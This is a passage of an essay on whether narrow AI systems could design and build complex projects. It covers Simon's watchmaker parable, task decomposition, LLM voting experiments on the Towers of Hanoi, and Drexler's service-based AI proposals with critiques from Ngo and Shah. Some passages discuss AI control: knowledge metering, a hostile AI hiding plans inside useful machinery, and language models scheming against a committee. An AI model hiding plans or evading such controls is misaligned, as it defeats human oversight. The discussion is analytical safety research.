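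Which view is right depends largely on whether people are nearby. Drexler's claim is plausible for a factory on Earth, where a few mechanics can keep a great many simple machines running. A factory on Mercury has no mechanics, so it needs machines that can do even the jobs that come up once a year, and machines that can repair those machines. One-off assembly is less of a problem than repair, because a replicating factory repeats the same assembly jobs in every cycle. Drexler makes a similar point about production on an enormous scale, where it becomes practical to mass-produce the machines for mass production. Repairs don't become routine so easily, although a factory could avoid some of them by replacing whole modules.

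The remaining task is designing the machines, which Drexler regards as the costly bottleneck. A chain of 1,000 devices needs 1,000 designs that fit together, and he expects generative AI to do much of this work. He cites a BBC report about a Chinese company that wanted a robot arm to move chess pieces. By the company's own account, using AI to help with the engineering cut the projected price from about $40,000 to $1,000. The saving is impressive, but it was for one product with a clear purpose, in a country with many suppliers and engineers.

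A self-replicating factory would be much harder to design. The NASA team's method was to look for anything the factory couldn't make, add a machine to make it, and then check whether the new machine had created further gaps. Designers would then have to confirm that the factory could make enough of each part, and make it fast enough. Changing one machine can mean rechecking all the others. Epoch AI complains that people who predict rapid technological change have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how hard particular technologies are to develop. In Epoch AI's own example of successful foresight, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later.

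Still, the factory needs only one design for each environment. People could spend decades on it with the help of narrow tools, then hand the finished plans to machines that didn't understand them. Engineers could also send new plans to Mercury as the factories reached each layer, since a radio delay of a few minutes hardly matters to work that takes years. But they would have to keep pace with factories that double every year or two, and without a general AI they could do that only if narrow systems could handle large parts of the design.

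## How a complex task is divided into small ones

Narrow systems can design a factory only if the work can be divided into pieces small enough for them. The second premise of the argument for a narrow builder is that complex engineering can be divided this way. Airliners offer some support for this, since firms build them even though nobody understands every part. But an engineer who designs only the landing gear still has general intelligence and can ask colleagues about the wing. The premise holds only if a much more limited worker can finish each piece and someone can work out how to divide the task.

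### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, gave the classic account of why division helps in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagines two watchmakers, Hora, who prospers, and Tempus, who loses his shop. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers often interrupt them by phone. Tempus's watch falls to pieces if he puts it down unfinished, so he has to start again after each interruption. Hora makes subassemblies of ten parts that hold together by themselves, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the subassembly he is working on.

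Suppose there is a 1% chance, *p*, that the phone rings while a watchmaker is adding any one part. Adding the last of *n* parts takes 1/(1 − *p*) tries on average, and before each try he has to assemble the other *n* − 1. If *S*ₙ is the average number of placements it takes to complete *n* parts, then

*S*ₙ = (1 + *S*ₙ₋₁)/(1 − *p*), with *S*₀ = 0,

which works out as

*S*ₙ = ((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1)/*p*.

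Tempus, for whom *n* is 1,000, needs about 2.3 million placements per watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but each takes only about 10.6 placements, so he needs about 1,170 per watch and works nearly 2,000 times as fast as Tempus.

Simon's own figure was 4,000. In *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (1996), notes for a computer engineering course at MIT, Jerome Saltzer credits his colleague Nancy Lynch with noticing that the calculation was wrong and Tom Leighton with the correct method. Simon multiplied three ratios. Hora has 111 times as many assemblies to complete, Tempus loses 20 times as much work at each interruption (100 parts against 5), and Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes. The 20 is wrong because it counts only the work lost to interruptions. Hora finishes nine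 attempts out of ten, and those take time too. On average, Hora places about 9.6 parts per attempt and Tempus about 100, so the ratio should be about 10.5, which roughly halves the final answer.

Hora's advantage grows so quickly with the size of the watch that the factor of two hardly matters. For a watch of 10,000 parts, Hora would need about 11,700 placements and Tempus more than 10⁴⁵. Anyone building something enormous therefore has to make it from smaller stable assemblies, as Hora does.

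However, the story assumes that Hora's watch was already designed to be built from pieces that hold together. Saltzer warns that the right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands that look equally plausible but are wrong. A hierarchical design may also need more components or rule out a function somebody wanted.

A task also divides more usefully when each part can be checked on its own, as another of Simon's examples shows. A safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, about 500 will do. Without the clicks, giving ten people one dial each wouldn't help, because none of them could tell when to stop turning. Similarly, a pump is a useful division of an engineering project if a test bench can show that it works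 before anyone installs it.

### Strong ties and weak ties

Few real systems divide as cleanly as the clicking safe. Most are what Simon calls nearly decomposable, meaning their parts interact strongly within modules and weakly between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later the cubicles in each room have nearly the same temperature, although the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature.

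In this arrangement, each room behaves almost independently of the others over a short period. Over a long period, a room is affected by the overall temperature of the other rooms, but not by what happens in any particular cubicle in them. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures.

This second property makes it possible to divide engineering work. The engineer who designs a hospital's ventilation needs to know how much heat the kitchen gives off in total, but not where each oven stands. The total is part of the interface, which is what the two sides have agreed they may assume about each other. The kitchen designer can then move the ovens without telling the ventilation engineer, as long as the total stays the same.

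Grouping parts into modules reduces the number of interactions to consider. Among 100 parts there are 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs, and any pair might interact. If the parts are grouped into ten modules of ten, each module has 45 pairs inside it, which makes 450. There are also 45 pairs of modules with one interface each, for a total of 495. If the modules are themselves grouped in tens, and the same is done at every higher level, the total stays close to five per part at any size. A million parts then have about five million relationships, compared with 500 billion if any part could interact with any other.

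The 4,500 pairs of parts that lie in different modules still exist. Each interface stands for 100 of them, on the assumption that the parts will affect each other only in the agreed ways. If the interface between a pump and a floor gives the pump's weight but leaves out its vibration, the floor may shake even though the count is still 495.

Simon concedes that few conceivable systems would be nearly decomposable. He thinks such systems are common in nature anyway, because systems made of stable parts are the ones that have had time to evolve. That is a good reason to expect modules in an animal, but a weaker reason to expect them in a newly invented factory. Saltzer suggests that the early World Wide Web had no hierarchy because it was a new invention that had not had time to evolve.

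In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers calls the assumption "a little optimistic", because the connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. For example, a pump's vibration may be too faint to notice until its speed matches the natural frequency of the floor. Engineers can safely ignore a weak connection when a small influence has a small effect, but they can't always tell in advance which connections behave like that. There is still good reason to expect large projects to divide to some extent, but someone has to find out how far each one divides.

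### Two tools for dividing work

One way to find out is to draw a design structure matrix, a square table with the same list of tasks down the side and along the top. A cross means the task in that row needs information from the task in that column. The example below is for a small workshop with a travelling crane under its roof.

| Task | Roof covering | Crane | Steel frame | Foundations | Wiring |
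|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof covering | – | | | | |
| Crane | | – | X | | |
| Steel frame | X | X | – | | |
| Foundations | | | X | – | |
| Wiring | | X | | | – |

If the designers work down the list, a cross below the diagonal causes no trouble, because the information is ready when they need it. A cross above the diagonal means that a task depends on one that nobody has done yet. Planners therefore reorder the list to put as many crosses as possible below the diagonal. In this example, one cross stays above it in any order. The frame has to carry the crane, so the frame's designer needs to know the crane's weight, while the crane's designer needs to know how far the frame will bend. Either one designer handles both, or two designers pass drafts back and forth until they agree. The roof covering can come first, and once the crane and frame are settled, two more specialists can do the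 foundations and the wiring at the same time.

Simon tabulates the heat flows in his building in much the same way. When he lists the cubicles room by room, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal. These blocks are the modules, and a project with small blocks suits narrow systems.

The blocks depend on facts about the world as well as on the product. If the workshop stands on soft ground, the foundations limit how heavy the frame can be. Someone has to know this to add the cross in the frame's row that puts three of the five tasks in one block.

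A design structure matrix shows whether tasks can be separated. A hierarchical task network, which comes from AI planning, does the separating. It starts with a large task and a library of methods, each of which replaces a task with smaller ones under stated conditions. For a brick wall, the library might be:

- To build a wall of *n* courses (rows of bricks), dig a trench, lay a footing and raise *n* courses.
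- To lay a footing in a dry trench, pour concrete and wait for it to set.
- To lay a footing in a wet trench, pump out the water and then lay a footing in a dry trench.
- To raise *n* courses, stop if *n* is zero. Otherwise lay one course and then raise *n* − 1 courses.
- To lay one course, spread mortar, place the bricks and check that they are level.

The planning program keeps replacing tasks with smaller ones until only actions remain that a worker or machine can carry out directly. If one method leads to a dead end, the program goes back and tries another. The fourth method refers to itself, so the same five lines can plan a wall of any height, which is consistent with the first premise.

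However, the plan may be bad. If asked for a wall of 1,200 courses, the program would plan one about 90 metres high with no more support than a garden wall, because its library contains nothing about walls falling over. It would also have no plan for a trench that runs into a gas main, unless someone had written a method for that. The program itself can be very narrow, but the people who wrote its library had to know about building.

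### A million steps without an error

Even a perfectly divided long project could fail if its workers make mistakes. A worker who gets 99% of steps right makes an error every 100 steps on average, and a large project may have millions of steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dividing a task into very small steps could solve this problem for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

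Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi as their task. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Other researchers had found earlier in 2025 that leading models of the time usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

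The MAKER system calls the model separately for every move. The prompt gives the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a method. The method is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model replies with its move and the new positions, which go into the prompt for the next call. It sees no other history, so confused reasoning from earlier calls can't distract it.

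MAKER checks for errors in two ways. It prompts the model for the same move several times, until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. It also discards any answer that reaches 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or is in the wrong format, even when a program could have repaired the format. The length limit is there because, in the experiment, answers of up to about 700 tokens were wrong about once in a thousand times, while longer ones were wrong about one time in ten, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular.

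Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models' error rates on samples of moves. Fairly small models did about as well as more advanced ones that reason at length, so they didn't need an expensive model. The freely downloadable gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but they chose gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one they had used to run gpt-oss-20B. They required a lead of three votes for each move, which meant at least three calls per move and more than three million in all. Even so, gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

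### Why voting works

The chance of success follows from a short argument. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*ʷ⁺ᵏ*q*ʷ. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*ʷ*q*ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first probability is (*p*/*q*)ᵏ times the second, whatever *w* is. The right answer is therefore (*p*/*q*)ᵏ times as likely to win as the wrong one, and

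chance that one step is right = 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)ᵏ).

For a task of *s* steps, all of which have to be right,

chance that the whole run is right = (1 + (*q*/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Lead required | If 99% of votes are right | If 99.9% of votes are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (take the first answer) | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 2 | effectively zero | 35% |
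| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

If each vote is correct 99% of the time, requiring a lead one vote larger makes an error at any step about 99 times less likely. A task 99 times as long therefore needs only one more vote of lead to keep the overall chance of an error about the same. Meyerson and colleagues show that the total computation grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, where *s* is the number of steps, which is only a little faster than the length of the task.

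This works only if the pieces are small. If each call had to make 1,000 moves, a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would rarely get them all right, and two samples would rarely agree. By the paper's formula, the cost per move of a usable vote would rise by a factor of 0.99⁻⁹⁹⁹, or about 23,000. The exponent is almost the same size as the one in the calculation of why Tempus failed.

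The formula also shows that voting makes things worse when the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If the model is right on a step only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to less than 2%. If even one step is like this, the average accuracy over a million steps matters little, because a single error spoils the run.

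The experiment came close to such a step. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other move. In the wrong answers, the model mistook a stack with disk 14 at the bottom for one with disk 14 at the top, so it put disk 13 on it. The model was evidently prone to this mistake in that position. Luckily, the wrong answers differed on where in the stack disk 13 ended up, so they counted as different answers and split the vote.

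### What people supplied

Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution. They gave the model the method and assumed that the division into steps was known in advance. This helped the model less than it might seem, because models most often suggest that same method when they aren't given one. But the Towers of Hanoi is a well-known puzzle that a few lines of ordinary code can solve, so knowing its textbook solution doesn't show that a model could divide up a task like designing a fusion reactor.

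The steps were also unusually easy to specify. Three short lists of numbers describe the puzzle completely, and each position has exactly one correct next move, so the system can count votes by checking whether answers match. Ten engineers asked to design a bracket would produce ten different designs, several of them good, so their votes could not be counted this way. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a scheme for using the same kind of voting in business software. The scheme depends on dividing the work into units that can be checked independently and whose outputs are similar enough to compare.

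In a physical project, the description of the current state can also be wrong. Each call in the experiment could rely on the disk positions from the previous call because the disks existed only as numbers. The TERMES robots had to keep track of their own positions, and people had to step in when something went wrong. A vote can settle where a weld should go, but a builder needs inspections to make sure the weld is sound.

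The workers weren't narrow systems either. gpt-4.1-mini can write a letter or explain how telephones work, and it only moved disks because it was prompted to do nothing else. Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps would make AI safer, since each call gets little information about the world and people can easily audit it. That may be right, but the safety would come from restricting the model's information, not from its lacking general knowledge. The workers' general ability hardly matters for the second premise, because a much simpler program could have made each move. It matters more for tasks whose small steps still require broad knowledge.

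### When the steps are not equally easy

A puzzle much shorter than the million-step run exposed the weakness of voting. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) compared the Towers of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two blocks of *n* coloured pieces along a row by sliding and jumping. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 when *n* is 12. They again supplied the method, made a separate call for each move and required a lead of three votes, but they left out the rule for discarding suspect answers.

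With OpenAI's o4-mini, this approach failed beyond *n* = 11. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, and it kept making the same mistake. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the model's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move, which explains why voting works so well there. Discarding long or badly formatted answers might have helped, but Pushkin and Abbé doubt that it would catch confident errors.

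The remedy was to make the pieces slightly larger. If several answers for a move all agree, the system accepts that answer. If they differ, it has the model play out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before, and then takes the vote from these longer sequences. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, so the model has a chance to detect and correct it. This let o4-mini solve puzzles up to *n* = 13. Different models also made errors on largely different moves, so a mixed group of voters might do better than copies of one model.

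A task can be divided into pieces that are too small, because a worker who sees only one step can't notice when that step makes no sense in context. The best size for a piece seems to depend on how much of the surrounding work a worker needs to see to recognise a mistake, and for real engineering that could be a lot.

### When nobody supplies the division

Meyerson and colleagues made a small start on tasks that the model has to divide itself. In a second experiment, they used some calls to the model to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the answers. They used other calls to vote on the proposed split, solve the pieces and vote on the results. The system could repeat the splitting up to a depth of five. With enough votes, it got 100% of the products of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of those with six digits. The model found the divisions without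 help, though schoolbooks teach a good way to divide long multiplication.

Later systems handle less tidy requests. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes software in which a model turns an everyday request into an ordered list of subtasks, while the program keeps track of the original request so that each subtask still serves it. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for small models that first scores each request's complexity, partly from its length and from words such as "list" or "design". The system passes simple requests to one agent and divides complex ones into subtasks, taking account of which depend on which. With this system, a model with seven billion parameters averaged 63% on 13 sets of test problems, a reported 12.3% improvement over using models without such a system.

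The scoring and dividing improved the smallest model's results by 3.6% and the largest model's by 7.9%, which is a difficulty for the idea of a narrow builder. If division only compensated for weak models, the smallest should have gained the most. A model may need to be fairly capable to divide a request well or to combine the answers, but the comparison doesn't separate these explanations. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that understand a goal but still split it into steps that are incomplete or in the wrong order, and on long tasks these errors affect the later steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that plans become outdated as the work proceeds, so dividing the task once at the start may not be enough.

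The clearest evidence that dividing a task is a skill of its own comes from programming. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) studies how to write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. One model, the divider, proposes intermediate goals, and a separate model, the solver, writes the code to reach each of them. The researchers trained one divider only to imitate a known correct set of goals for each training problem, and another to propose goals that the solver could reach. The first divider matched the correct goals more often, but the second led to more correct programs on two of the three main sets of problems. The second also succeeded on some problems where the solver failed when given the correct goals. On the third set, where the order of the steps was fixed, the two dividers did equally well.

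A good division therefore depends on the workers as well as the task. Hora could choose subassemblies of ten parts because he knew how often the phone rang and how much he could do between calls. Whoever divides the work of building a space station among thousands of narrow systems would need to know what each one can do, across every trade involved, and none of those systems would have that knowledge.

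## An engineering system made of narrow specialists

Drexler has been thinking about how to organise such a collection since the 1980s. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he divided artificial intelligence into two kinds. Technical AI deals with the physical world and leads towards machines that do engineering and science. Social AI deals with people and leads towards machines that can pass for human in conversation, the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Drexler expected technical AI to do more to speed up technology, and he thought it might be easier to build. A machine that passes Turing's test has to imitate human knowledge and ways of thinking, whereas a machine that designs bridges can think in any way that produces sound bridges.

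This is an early form of the premise that engineering skill can stay narrow. But a machine with only technical AI could not work out what a planning committee wanted, so somebody would have to describe the job to it in physical terms. Nearly thirty years later, Drexler proposed a system that uses both kinds of AI and keeps them in separate parts.

### One request, from sketch to catalogue

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) assumes a deliberately difficult situation in which AI systems can already improve other AI systems rapidly and nobody understands how they work inside. Companies will use them anyway because they are so profitable, and nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent agent. An appendix sketches an engineering system that people might use safely in the meantime. It describes the parts only in general terms, but a simple example shows how they fit together.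 Suppose a town wants a timber footbridge over a river 30 metres wide.

The town's staff talk to a "chat-and-sketch bot", which can handle their language, their preferences, and the words and diagrams of bridge-building. It asks how many people might stand on the bridge at once and how high the river floods, then produces annotated diagrams and a table of performance criteria. A second program, the specification generator, turns these into a formal description of a physical problem that mentions neither the town nor the river. The description specifies two supports 30 metres apart, a load spread evenly between them, no more than 100 mm of sag, and a space underneath that must stay empty.

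Design generators then propose candidates, sometimes starting from a catalogue of earlier designs. Design evaluators test each candidate against the physical limits and score its performance, and they can send difficult calculations to a separate simulation server. Suppose the first candidate rests on solid beams that would sag 150 mm under a full crowd. A solid beam's sag is inversely proportional to the cube of its depth, so beams 15% deeper would sag about 99 mm (150/1.15³). The generators propose these deeper beams, and the evaluators' tests show that they meet the sag limit but hang down into the forbidden space.

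If every candidate design fails at least one requirement, an explanation generator translates the conflict from physical terms into plain language. The bot can then tell the town that it can't combine timber beams, a level deck and that much room for floodwater. The town agrees to raise the deck and put a ramp at each end, the bot updates the requirements, and the loop runs again.

When a design passes, the evaluators can send it to a curator, which adds it to the catalogue if it is new and good enough. Ideally the curator stores a general recipe, with the span and the load left as variables, because this takes up less space than the full details of one bridge and suits more later jobs. The system can then reuse the recipe for another town with a 35-metre river, even though the programs that designed the first town's bridge keep no memory of it.

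The interface can hold a conversation, but it takes no part in the engineering. All the engineering ability is in the generators, the evaluators, and the programs and catalogue that support them. These parts can't hold a conversation, and they don't need human language to do their work.

A working system would need many more parts than this. Drexler suggests copying engineering organisations, which split a product's requirements into requirements for its subsystems, and then split the design work among specialists in fields such as structures, optics and electronics, who pass drafts back and forth. He treats dividing a task as one more specialty. That is reasonable for footbridges, because firms have been dividing up that work for generations. But nobody has designed a complete lunar factory, so the system would have no existing division of the work to copy.

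### How the specialists stay narrow

The narrow specialists come, perhaps surprisingly, from a general learner. Drexler separates the ability to learn from what a system has already learned. Infants have plenty of the first and very little of the second. He would have an advanced AI rewrite itself as briefly as possible, on condition that the result could still learn whatever a set of tests required. In slightly simplified notation:

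Improve(initial AI, initial AI, shortest description that passes the tests) → distilled learner

The first term is the AI that does the rewriting, the second is the AI it rewrites, and the third is the standard for success. "MDL" in the report's title stands for minimum description length.

A short description of a learner leaves out most facts about the world, because they take up space and the learner can acquire them later. A system that knows no words, for example, can't work out by pure reasoning whether the people around it speak English or Chinese. History and most of biology can't be worked out that way either, and even chemistry depends on measured quantities such as the mass of the electron. The distilled learner would keep something like mathematics and logic and lose nearly everything else, including any detailed plan for acting on the world, since such a plan is full of facts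 that a learner doesn't need.

A hostile AI might try to hide a plan inside machinery that does useful work. Drexler replies that the rewriting process could replace that machinery with a new, compact version without anyone needing to understand the original. This is persuasive only if the AI doing the rewriting isn't hostile too. He does assume that developers can start applying these controls before any system is dangerous enough to resist them, if necessary by returning to an earlier version and redeveloping it along a safer path.

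Teachers then train copies of the learner for different jobs and control everything each copy sees, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. One copy might study the structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft and learn nothing about language or politics. After training, a second round of compression can remove whatever the job doesn't require, including the ability to learn.

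Once a specialist is at work, it starts every task from the same saved state, so it can't combine the clues about the world that each job contains. From enough footbridge specifications, a clever system that remembered its jobs could work out roughly how much people weigh and perhaps where the strongest winds blow. The specialist also receives only a formal description of the task and returns a result in similar notation, such as an equation or an engineering specification, so a specialist that designs beams can't ask what a beam is for.

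These restrictions are weaker in some fields than in others. Drexler acknowledges that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from samples of everyday knowledge. The catalogue also partly undoes the effect of starting each job afresh, because it carries information between jobs. Storing only general recipes should limit that information mostly to engineering.

In this scheme, the finished builder contains no general intelligence, but its makers need a very powerful one to produce it, and would need it again for each new specialty the work required. Developers could instead train narrow systems directly, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo, but ordinary methods might not produce specialists good enough to design a lunar factory.

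### Two warnings from Drexler

Drexler gives several precedents for building broad abilities out of specialists, including the visual, auditory and motor areas of the brain, engineering teams, market economies and large computer programs. Each can do far more than any of its components. This supports the claim that narrow systems could build something complex, but it also means that people could assemble a risky system from safe parts. Drexler therefore says that his techniques can't ensure safety by themselves. Somebody has to examine each arrangement of specialists as well as each specialist, and check whether the whole behaves like an agent.

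His other warning concerns means–ends analysis, which compares the present state with a goal and looks for steps that would close the gap. If a signal arrives too early, an automated circuit designer adds a delay, then moves another component to make room for it. If a factory needs a permit, and the permit needs three more votes, a strategist looks for a way to win them. Drexler points out that circuit design and strategic planning lie on a continuum of this kind of reasoning.

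The circuit designer and the strategist differ in the facts and actions available to them, so the method has no natural stopping point between the two. If a bridge-designing system acquired facts about landowners and budgets, it might begin to plan around them without reasoning any differently. Drexler's open questions include where the boundary lies between low-risk tools and high-risk agents, and how far a system might get by inference from what it already knows.

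### From engineering to every other task

In a 2018 talk, Drexler argued that researchers should base their picture of advanced AI on the many AI systems that already existed, rather than on analogies with human thinking, which dated from a time when researchers had little else to work from. Most of those systems provided services, such as translating text or recognising images. In his 2019 report, he extended the idea of combining specialists beyond engineering to every kind of task, and called it comprehensive AI services.

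Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Drexler's report, defines a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Footbridge design fits this definition if the programs get a fixed amount of computing power and stop when they deliver one set of plans. Unlike the 2015 scheme, this definition allows a service to contain a great deal of information about the world, as long as its task stays bounded.

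The system can be called "comprehensive" mainly because one of its services develops new services. Suppose the town asks for a cable car and no existing service can design one. The development service would interpret the request, ask about anything unclear and suggest ways of meeting it. It would then train a new specialist or combine several old ones, and test the result. Afterwards it would monitor the new service in use and upgrade it in response to feedback. The cable-car designer wouldn't have to learn on the job. Because it wouldn't change from one job to the next, its developers could test it thoroughly before anyone relied on it.

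Drexler expects the development service to become more automatic. He argues that advances in AI will make it possible to automate human tasks bit by bit, including the parts of AI research that people still do. AI would then speed up the improvement of AI, without any single system rewriting itself. In 2019, he thought that fundamental innovations would still depend on human insight for some time.

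Drexler calls a collection that can supply itself with any skill it lacks generally intelligent, because it can learn and solve problems in unfamiliar domains. None of its parts has to be generally intelligent. For example, the service that trained the cable-car designer can't design cable cars itself, and the designer it produced can't learn other skills. The collection has much the same functions as a general agent and differs partly in how they are organised.

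Drexler also denies that the collection is effectively one large agent. The agent that worries people has a single set of goals and judges every outcome by them. Services can compete for the same job or criticise each other's work, and a group whose members have different goals needn't behave as if it had one goal. Drexler doesn't expect a service to become more ambitious when developers push hard to improve it. Shah's summary gives the example of designing a racing car for speed and a bus for passengers, which makes each better at its job but doesn't produce a vehicle that can do everything. Similarly, a service that developers keep improving at beam design should lose abilities that don't help it design beams.

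### Would integrated agents win?

Even if a collection of services could do everything, people might prefer a single system that did it better. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepted that services could probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AI. His main objection was that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine well enough to compete with a unified agent.

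Ngo's example of a task that is hard to divide was writing his comments on Drexler's ideas. He had to keep an overall impression of those ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how to split this between a service that understood the ideas and a service that wrote essays. He allowed that an advanced AI could have modules, but thought that modules whose jobs people can specify, or even understand, would do worse than modules the system had organised for itself during training. If modules without a known job counted as services, so would each lobe of the human brain.

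He also observed that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services turn out to need the same faculties, merging the services would be more efficient. A merged system that could learn new tasks as quickly as a person does wouldn't need retraining for each one, and it would closely resemble the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

Merging would be less attractive if services were easy to combine, but something has to choose the services for a new job and make them work together. Ngo thought this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world. Its task might also last as long as the project it supervised, so the overseer would be much harder to keep bounded than a translator or a beam designer. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. The question would then be how well the divided version could compete.

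This is a serious problem for the third premise, which allows people to do the coordinating where machines can't. The town's staff can oversee a footbridge, but Ngo expected competition to push people out of that role on larger projects. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice, and the system that replaces the executive might receive an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

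Shah had a different reason to doubt that services would be competitive. In computer vision and language processing, a single network trained on a whole task had tended to outperform a system that people divided into stages. He expected services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computing power, but he expected integrated systems to overtake them at most tasks as computing power, data and models grew. However, he thought it reasonable to predict that even the integrated systems would stay specialised for bounded tasks. For example, a single opaque network could design excellent bridges and do nothing else.

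In emails that Shah posted below his summary, Drexler replied that general agents seem more flexible and efficient only because of an "illusion of simplicity". An opaque box looks simple because nobody can see the mechanism inside. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a general agent would be simple to build, but a weaker one to Shah, whose evidence was about performance, because a complicated system can still do the job better.

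Another participant in the discussion, Wei Dai, questioned whether much time would pass between the arrival of services and that of general agents. He asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. Shah thought that Drexler wouldn't call this a general agent, and noted that people could still inspect the plan before the second service acted on it. However, whoever built the system might not want to wait for that inspection.

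### One technology, many services

What happened next supported Shah and Ngo on the technology. Drexler returned to his report in 2023, after the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. He wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models had shown that one general technology could translate, summarise documents, write code and answer medical questions. This undercut his argument that a general system would have to be more complex than a collection of services, in his words "significantly (but not decisively)". He also conceded that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought, and that people would probably build them although services had reduced their value. (The order suggested by *Engines of Creation* was wrong too, since machines learned to converse fluently before they could take over an engineer's job.)

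Drexler still thinks the framework fits, because it concerns what AI systems do and how people organise them, regardless of the underlying technology. He says a general model makes specialists easier to produce. Developers can adapt it to a task with further training or just a prompt, and the adapted versions can be cheaper, better at the task and more reliable. Language models can also apply existing knowledge without learning from each job, and developers can choose whether to give them lasting memory or let them communicate with other models. He proposed much the same controls in 2015.

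Drexler adds that practical applications were already combining several models and tools, and that he knows of no persuasive argument for preferring one powerful agent to an equally capable group of task-focused ones. He expects the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate the other models, until together they can do the work of a general agent. This arrangement is close to Ngo's overseer, but Drexler expects that dividing the work among models will make the system easier for people to direct, monitor and correct.

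The framework still holds, but its specialists are now language models, like the one that moved disks in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, and these are not narrow in the sense that the original argument needed. A beam designer of the 2015 kind couldn't scheme against a planning committee, because it had no information about committees. With a different prompt, a language model that had designed the beam could also write a persuasive letter to the committee. Drexler describes the task focus of language models as flawed but bounded, and he found it far from reassuring that they can readily play the part of a harmful agent.

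## Specification, integration and surprises

Drexler's footbridge turned out well because the town's staff could settle whatever the software could not. Under the third premise of the argument for a narrow builder, people like them do any dividing, joining and repairing that narrow systems can't. Problems between the subtasks take several forms. The specification may omit something nobody thought of, such as a yearly regatta whose boats have tall masts. Two parts may each work as their designers promised but interfere with each other. Or something may happen that no plan covers, such as a flood that carries off half the timber. Better specialist systems would help only a little, because each handles only its own piece.

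### The building next to the reactor

An optimist and a sceptic worked through most of these problems in a long online argument about fusion power. The optimist said that fusion "just" needs a lot of engineering, and the sceptic doubted that robots could take over much of that work.

The optimist compares building a reactor to warehouse work, where robots already sort and move packages on a large scale. The optimist concedes that designing a reactor is different, but argues that building one mostly consists of fetching parts, putting them in place and fastening them. People would choose the type of reactor, say a stellarator, which holds very hot gas inside twisted magnets. They would then give a series of limited orders. One system would design the electrical substation and a plain, warehouse-like building for it, to stated dimensions. Others would make the superconducting wire, wind the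 magnets, machine the casings and bring everything to the assembly area. When the prototype was finished, people would tell the robots to build another and to ask for help when they needed it.

The robots would learn by imitating recordings of people and other robots, then practise in simulation. On the job, each robot would keep predicting what its cameras should show a moment later. If the predictions differed too much from the actual images, it would call a human supervisor. The optimist thinks repair could be nearly as mechanical. Each module tests itself, the robot replaces the one that looks faulty, and if the fault persists, it replaces the next one it suspects.

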